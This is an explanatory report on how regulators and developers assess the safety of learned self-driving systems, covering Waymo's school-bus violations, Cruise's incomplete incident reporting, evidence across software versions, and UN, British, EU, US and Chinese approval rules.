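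Companies also have to show that a fix works, which is hard when the fault is rare. Waymo brought two cars to Austin for a four-hour test with seven school buses, and the district then recorded two or three more violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the cars made 100 passes and the fault appeared once in every 1,000 passes, the test had about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it.

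In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, over school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The problem therefore persisted, though the fix may have made the violations less frequent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness.

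Austin found its cases only because its school buses carry cameras. An assistant police chief for the district told Fox 7 Austin that bus drivers had reported none of the violations (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Staff found them when they reviewed old video after the Atlanta incident. A city without bus cameras could have the same problem and record no cases.

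Britain has no general duty to stop for a school bus, so millions of miles in London would provide no evidence that a car would obey such a rule. A developer entering an American city would have to write the requirement, test it and set up an indicator before the first driverless trip.

### Should the fleet stop while engineers fix a fault?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its ODD until it could handle them. Waymo defends its refusal by citing its low injury rate. If human drivers took over its trips during school hours, some kinds of crash might increase. That is a reasonable argument against suspending the whole service, but a weaker one against avoiding particular streets for a few minutes. Koopman notes that school districts publish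 bus stops and estimated times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

Koopman also compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymos in Austin with a rate of roughly 1 per cent among human drivers. This comparison is too rough to show whether Waymos or people drive better around buses, because a robotaxi is on the road for far more of the day than a private car. Violations per encounter with a bus would be a better measure. His stronger evidence is the district's finding that about 98 per cent of people cited did not receive a second citation that semester. Waymo's cars share their software, so one uncorrected fault can produce violations throughout the fleet.

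Waymo has restricted its service for other faults. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway works in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The April measures dealt with ramp closures in Phoenix and did not prevent a different failure in the Bay Area. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo also tightened its weather restrictions before a separate recall in April.

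The developer should decide before release which breaches will trigger a restriction, because managers will find that decision harder while passengers are waiting. In the tram city, a confirmed breach of the tram-door threshold could automatically close the main streets to the fleet until the developer has found the cause and tested a fix.

### How many old miles count for a new version?

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school-bus fault. Koopman argues that miles driven by earlier versions are doubtful evidence about the current one. He is clearly right about school buses, but Waymo's overall crash rates have stayed low through many releases, which gives some reason to think that safety carries over from one version to the next.

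Suppose version 1 drove its 10 million London miles without a serious-injury crash. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 0.3 such crashes per million miles. If all those miles count as evidence for version 2, the same limit applies to it from the first day, which might be reasonable if the developer had changed only the passenger display. If none of them count, version 2 starts with no upper limit on its crash rate and must build up its own record.

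Evidence of similarity can justify something in between. The developer runs both versions through a representative sample of London encounters and counts how often version 2 chooses a materially different speed or path. It then tests those differences in closed-loop simulation and on a track. Where the versions behave alike, version 1's record still applies, so

r₂ ≤ r₁ + d × q,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two crash rates, d is the number of differences per million miles and q is the chance that a difference leads to a serious crash.

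If the versions differ once every 1,000 miles, d is 1,000 per million miles. If 3,000 tests of randomly chosen differences produce no serious crash, q is at most about 0.001. The limit for version 2 is then 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.3 per million miles. Version 2 would have the same limit if it had driven 2.3 million clean miles, which is 23 per cent of version 1's record. If the versions differed once every 100 miles, the limit would be 10.3 per million miles, equivalent to only about 3 per cent of version 1's record.

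The calculation depends on the simulator being accurate, and combining two 95 per cent limits guarantees only about 90 per cent confidence in the result. A low overall d can also hide large differences in one kind of situation. For example, a new version might behave much like its predecessor except at school buses, and drive past most of them. The developer should calculate d separately for each kind of situation, and should not count evidence from version 1 towards version 2 where the behaviour has changed a lot.

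### When remote staff give the wrong answer

One of Austin's violations involved a person as well as the software. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out. It sent a query to *remote assistance*, staff who advise the cars from a distance, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

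Retraining the driving model might not have prevented this, because the car had already stopped correctly. The safety case also needs claims about the agents, including what they can see, how much time they have and which of their answers can make a car move. Small error rates matter in a large fleet. If cars asked about 500 school buses a week and agents were wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would give five wrong answers a week. The developer could require a second agent to confirm any answer that sends a car past a stopped bus, and track how often the two disagree.

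Requests for help can also rise suddenly. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes Waymos blocking traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out the traffic lights. A developer that plans for the average number of requests may have too few agents on such a day.

Remote staff also help after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

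### Who can see the data?

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA (2026)). But a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything may not trigger a crash report. Regulators who rely on crash reports can therefore miss a dangerous driving pattern until somebody is hurt.

NHTSA can demand much more once it investigates. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, how the company had learned of the incident, and video with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked whether the system's approach varied by location and how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which the agency needs to know to calculate a failure rate. A company that does not respond fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation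 per day.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an online report on the recall query, notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Most of Austin's published cases date from before December 2025, but NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November. The agency has therefore probably counted cases that the public cannot examine.

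Outsiders also have trouble checking a company's account of a single crash. Waymo says its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child in Santa Monica. It also says that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Investigators have video from Waymo's cameras and a school's, but anyone testing the 14 mph figure independently would also need the model and its inputs.

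ITF recommends mandatory reporting of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distances driven and the driving environments. It suggests that near misses may be relevant too, and wants formal procedures, like those in aviation, so that the whole industry learns from each incident. In September 2025, the UN working party on automated vehicles backed work on a common resource for sharing information, after a workshop discussed in-service monitoring reports and national traffic rules (GRVA, 2025). The tram city's developer could use such a resource to learn how other companies' cars had failed around trams before its own cars made the same mistakes.

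### What Cruise left out of its reports

Incident data are useful only if the company reports them honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre that engineers had intended to make it safer after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse.

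Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In meetings with officials, Cruise representatives relied on a video to show what had happened, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not describe the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings.

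California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they responded to a collision, but a software update could not repair its relations with regulators. In 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

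An assessor who examined only Cruise's driving model could have found the fault in its response to a collision, but not the company's willingness to leave out the worst part of a crash when reporting it. The tram city's developer can make honest reporting a claim in the safety case and test it. Each quarter, an outside auditor could choose 20 incidents at random, compare the raw video with what the developer told the regulator, and treat any serious omission as a breach.

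## What do regulators require before a learned driver may carry people?

The tram city's developer needs legal permission before its cars can carry passengers without a supervisor, and the evidence it must provide depends on the country. Under *type approval*, which Europe and Japan use, a government authority examines a model of car before the manufacturer may sell it. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the car meets federal standards, and the government can investigate and order a recall afterwards. A developer may also need an *operating permit*, which allows a company to run a service in a stated area.

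| Regime | Who judges the evidence | What they examine | How the rules treat a learned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | Safety management, safety case, tests and incident reports | Like any other ADS, with end-to-end models on the agenda for later amendments |
| EU type-approval | A member state's approval authority | Much the same | Like any other ADS, though the AI Act affects future vehicle rules |
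| British permits for driverless passenger services | The government, with the local licensing authority's consent | The proposed service and its safety | Like any other ADS |
| US federal law | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards | Equipment and crash protection, then defects | No standard for driving ability |
| California's permits | Two state agencies | The developer's certifications, test record and passenger safety plan | Like any other ADS |
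| China | The industry ministry and city governments | The model of car, then its use in named areas | National rules that add detail to the UN text |

### Two UN rulebooks for automated driving

The UN rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include EU countries, Britain and Japan. When an authority in one member country approves a vehicle, other members that apply the regulation recognise the approval.

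Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. The GTR contains similar technical requirements but no system of shared approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start the process of adopting some or all of a GTR into national law. A member that cannot do so must tell the UN why in writing. The GTR therefore gives nobody permission to sell a car until a country acts on it.

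WP.29, the UN's main forum for vehicle regulation, adopted both texts in June 2026. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the British firm Shoosmiths, dates the vote on the GTR to 24 June. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but delay applying it.

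At the same time, WP.29 amended around ninety older regulations so that they can also apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Both versions require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority that applies Regulation No. 185 audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the life of the ADS. In the tram city, an auditor might ask who can stop a release, or how a tram driver's complaint reaches the engineers.

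Such an audit achieves little if it checks only that procedures exist. One proposal for the official guidance would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. Its stated purpose is to streamline the text. But Cruise had channels for communicating with NHTSA and still left the dragging out of its first written reports.

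The manufacturer also submits a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and drives on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the same combination in the GTR. Arithmetic helps explain why the UN rules rely more on safety cases and audits than on fixed pass marks. If a car passed all 50 of an authority's track tests, the authority could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the car would fail no more than about 6 per cent of similar tests. A few dozen tests can confirm that a brake works, but the authority needs the developer's evidence to learn about rare mistakes at tram stops.

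A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement. Until the members correct this, two competent authorities could check different things on the same car.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-related incidents and system failures, and the car has to store data that investigators can use. These requirements also have gaps. In July 2026, experts working on the guidance removed provisions about where a car stops in an emergency. They postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision while the car is still there, such as when a car halts on the rails in the tram city.

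Regulators would also like warning signs that appear before a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of two possible measures, time to collision and following distance, on American recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83 per cent of the time. Following distance scored 0.883. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, either measure would raise many false alarms if a regulator used it alone. The results come from human drivers, so they may not hold for a learned one.

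The members plan at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The new working group's first meeting is in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its list of subjects includes remote assistance, software updates and end-to-end AI. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, sensibly describes the 2026 texts in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

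### The UN working group on AI

WP.29 set up a separate informal working group on AI in March 2025, after a proposal from Britain and Germany. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), it did so because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while approval authorities and the *technical services* that carry out tests for them had no frame of reference for auditing how the AI was developed.

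The group's tasks were to review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice and advise WP.29 on whether to publish it. In March 2026, WP.29 revised the terms of reference because the original one-year plan was ambitious. The group held its twelfth session in October 2026 but does not appear to have issued its guidance yet. WMG's proposal for assessing datasets remains a suggestion to regulators.

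Retraining is a difficult subject for this group. An earlier WP.29 document recommended that software updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification (GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024)). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed instead that authorities audit a company's *AI management system*, which covers data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One advantage it claims is that authorities would not need to approve each model update again.

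The Dutch plan suits a developer that retrains every month, since an authority could hardly repeat a full approval each time. But good procedures do not guarantee a good model. Waymo had a safety committee and a staged release process, and its August 2025 software still drove past school buses. Regulators could compromise by requiring a new review when an update changes the car's behaviour by more than an agreed amount. The UN list of subjects for the second phase includes thresholds for updates, but someone will have to decide how to measure the change.

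Japan has asked the members to consider end-to-end models specifically. Its October 2026 paper recognises their benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It also lists three concerns: outsiders can see little of how the model decides, they may struggle to reproduce its behaviour, and accident investigators may be unable to find the root cause. Japan proposes that the members first agree on the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. For now, the developer of an end-to-end model must meet the general requirements, and the authority must decide what evidence is enough.

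### Britain's authorisations and pilot permits

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a car as self-driving. The car must be able to travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, with nobody monitoring it, in the locations and circumstances its maker intends. So an authorisation for inner London would not have to cover a British city with trams on its main streets.

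The transport secretary must consider a *Statement of Safety Principles* when judging what is acceptable. The government must write this statement with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these cars than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second, for example by drawing passengers away from trains and adding traffic.

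The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025. In July 2026, Gardner listed the Act's secondary legislation and guidance, including the rules on authorisation, as still to come. Once the scheme is running, a company will remain legally responsible for how each authorised car drives, and journeys without a responsible person on board will need a licensed operator. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

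While this scheme is unfinished, companies can apply for a permit to run an *automated passenger service*. Applications opened in May 2026, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A permit lasts up to five years and exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus laws that assume a human driver. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL), must consent. The permit covers the service and does not mean that the car would qualify for authorisation under the full scheme.

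### Learned drivers with a person watching

A learned driver can reach the road much sooner if a person supervises it. UN Regulation No. 171 covers *driver control assistance systems*, which steer, accelerate and brake while the human driver remains responsible for the vehicle. The driver must constantly monitor both the road and the system, and the car must check that the driver is paying attention and warn them if not.

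An authority can approve a driver-assistance system that would be unsafe without a human driver, so the approval is little evidence that the system is safe for driverless use. For instance, evidence that the car warns a distracted driver is irrelevant when there is no driver. A carmaker that sells Wayve's software as an assistance feature and later wants to make the same car driverless has to apply for a different approval with different evidence.

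London's robotaxi service also relies on a supervisor, but it runs under private hire law rather than Regulation No. 171. In August 2026, TfL granted private hire licences to some of Wayve's cars. This completed what Wayve and Uber call the "triple lock", under which the operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority. As Popa explains, these licences require a human driver, and the companies did not use the new permit route.

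TfL inspected the cars against its policy and safety standards before licensing them. The companies' statement does not mention an assessment of the driving model. The trips follow the government's code of practice for trials.

TfL approved a small trial of up to 15 cars for one year, according to the London Assembly's transport committee, as reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). If all 15 cars each drove 40,000 miles without an injury crash, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of five such crashes per million miles for the car and supervisor together. Wayve should still learn a good deal about passengers, pick-up points and common driving problems during the year.

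Driverless rides would need further approvals, according to The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*. Kendall expects to offer driverless rides in future Nissan-built cars, not in the current Mustangs. No driverless permit for Wayve appears to have been made public by the end of November 2026. In August, Waymo still planned to offer driverless rides in London before the end of the year, and Baidu expected to open its service to the public in 2027.

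### The government's agreement with Wayve

In May 2026, Wayve signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Business and Trade (2026). The department will work with supportive local authorities to find places for Wayve's services, and the two will share lessons from those services to inform regulation. They also plan to cooperate on research, skills and international standards. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no public money.

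The memorandum commits the government to supporting the development of "trusted safety assurance methods" with Wayve, whose own products will be judged by those methods. It does not approve any car, and while the business department promotes industry, the Department for Transport is responsible for the self-driving rules. Regulators need Wayve's knowledge, because few other British organisations have operated a learned driver at this scale. But they should also take evidence from competitors, road users and independent engineers, and keep the officials who judge an application separate from those who promote the industry.

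### EU approval and the indirect reach of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced EU rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, which audits its safety management, examines its documents and has the car tested. At first, a manufacturer could use the rules for no more than 1,500 cars of one type a year. Member states still decide where driverless cars may operate and in what services, so a German approval would not by itself let a company open a robotaxi service in Paris.

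The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes detailed duties on developers of high-risk AI, but most of it does not apply directly to vehicles, which already had their own approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

Those requirements include that training and test data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, which would matter a great deal for learned drivers. If the Commission wrote this into vehicle law, authorities would need a way to measure compliance, and the problems with choosing factors, weights and limits for a dataset would become legal problems. Until then, a manufacturer of learned drivers cannot treat the AI Act as its approval procedure, and an authority cannot use the Act to reject a car merely because the training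 data contained few trams.

### The United States and China

US federal law does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, which deal mostly with equipment and crash protection. No federal standard tests whether an ADS gives way to pedestrians, so a car with ordinary controls can meet all the standards however its learned driver behaves. NHTSA has examined how 81 of the standards could apply to automated vehicles, because some were written for vehicles with a person at the controls. A manufacturer whose design cannot comply may ask for an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

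NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects and seek recalls after release, as it did with Waymo's school-bus fault. It also requires companies to report certain crashes. In March 2026, it asked to extend this requirement with less paperwork and a stronger focus on safety-critical information (NHTSA, 2026). Narrower reports cost companies less but might leave out details that reveal a pattern, such as a series of minor bumps at tram stops.

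The United States supported the GTR, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) emphasises that it uses a safety case instead of a single performance limit. NHTSA has not made the GTR binding and is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, so federal guidance on these subjects could take some time.

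States fill part of the gap in federal regulation. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes state governments as the main operational regulators of automated driving because there is no unified federal framework.

In California, a company needs permits from two agencies to carry paying passengers without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. For a deployment permit, the developer must state the car's ODD, certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that ODD, and describe its testing. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and requires a passenger safety plan. Both agencies depend heavily on what the developer submits, but they can quickly suspend permits if a company's account turns out to be incomplete.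 Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a formal notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

China's national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, the country's representative told UN regulators in January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A car that satisfies the GTR may therefore need more evidence in China. The industry ministry decides which models may go on sale. In December 2025, it approved its first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for limited use on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. City governments grant separate permits for robotaxi services.

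### When one country's approval meets another's traffic rules

Mutual recognition could save developers much repeated work. If one authority has already audited the safety management system and checked that the car can stop after a computer fails, another country gains little by repeating this work. Khastgir welcomed the UN rules for this reason, saying they will help prevent fragmented approaches that have caused confusion and extra work (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). EU law already uses many UN regulations within its type-approval system (EUR-Lex).

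Traffic rules are harder to share. Suppose the Dutch authority approves a learned driver and the tram city is in another country, where cars must stop behind a tram whose doors are open. The Dutch approval is useful there only if the manufacturer has shown that the car obeys the local rule. The UN standard of a "competent and careful human driver" may also vary between countries. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and account for national differences.

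A proposal for automated lane-keeping systems, which an earlier UN regulation covers, would have the manufacturer summarise its tests and its assessment of traffic rules for each territory where the system can be active. The approving authority would notify the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval, and they could raise objections. Carmakers' and suppliers' associations oppose compulsory notice but would share the safety documents and a list of compliant territories (GlobalAutoRegs).

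Advance notice seems worth the delay, because the tram city's authorities are more likely than the Dutch to notice that a rule about open doors is missing. However, 30 days is not long for a country with few specialists to examine a safety case, and if it raised no objections in that time, that would not mean anyone had checked.

Recognition also makes every country depend on the competence of the authority that grants the approval. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft regulation's requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to receiving countries, and Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the granting authority. A small country can therefore rely on another's experts, which is one of the main benefits of recognition. But a manufacturer can usually choose where to apply, so it might prefer an authority that asks fewer questions.

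A local authority has to judge more than the vehicle. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, distinguishes vehicle approval, which assesses the car, from deployment approval, which assesses it in the environment where it will operate. Under this division, the tram city could accept a foreign assessment of the car and ask only for the local supplement to the safety case.

Wayve faces a related problem because it supplies software to several manufacturers, while approval under the UN rules normally covers a whole vehicle's ADS. A British paper of October 2026 considers approving an ADS as a *separate technical unit*, as authorities already do with some components. This could avoid repeating the same assessment for every model. But the paper warns that requirements may be hard to split between supplier and carmaker, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility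 could become unclear. Some tests would still have to take place in each vehicle.

### Can an authority judge a model it did not build?

An assessor of a learned driver needs to understand statistics, machine learning and the local roads, as well as ordinary vehicle safety. Few approval authorities were set up to make such assessments. Sweden told WP.29 in March 2026 that somebody needs to clarify, in the longer term, how authorities and technical services should assess AI. The qualifications of these authorities and services also remain an open issue in UN talks on virtual testing (GlobalAutoRegs).

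HORIBA MIRA notes that a regulator may find it impractical to scrutinise full safety cases, and suggests that companies provide a safety case report with the necessary information. This is practical, but the company decides what the report emphasises, so the assessor should be free to inspect the evidence behind it.

Suppose a safety case rests on 2,000 documents, and 20 of them contain a serious error. An assessor who reads 100 chosen at random has about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. Reading about 280 would raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the company chooses which 100 to show, the chance could be zero. Even a modest random inspection can therefore be valuable, if the assessor recognises an error when reading it.

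An authority needs to choose tests that the developer has not seen, run them on the exact version of the driving model that will go into the cars, and receive the full results. It doesn't necessarily need to copy the network or understand its weights. It should be able to repeat a surprising failure. Repeatability is one of Japan's worries about end-to-end systems. If the developer cannot reproduce the conditions in which its car drove past an open tram door, the authority cannot confirm that a later version has fixed the fault.

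Smaller authorities could share specialists and compare the questions they ask. A new UN workshop on applying Regulation No. 185 and the GTR, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026 and invited members to submit practical questions. A useful first question would be what other authorities do when a manufacturer refuses to let them run their own tests.
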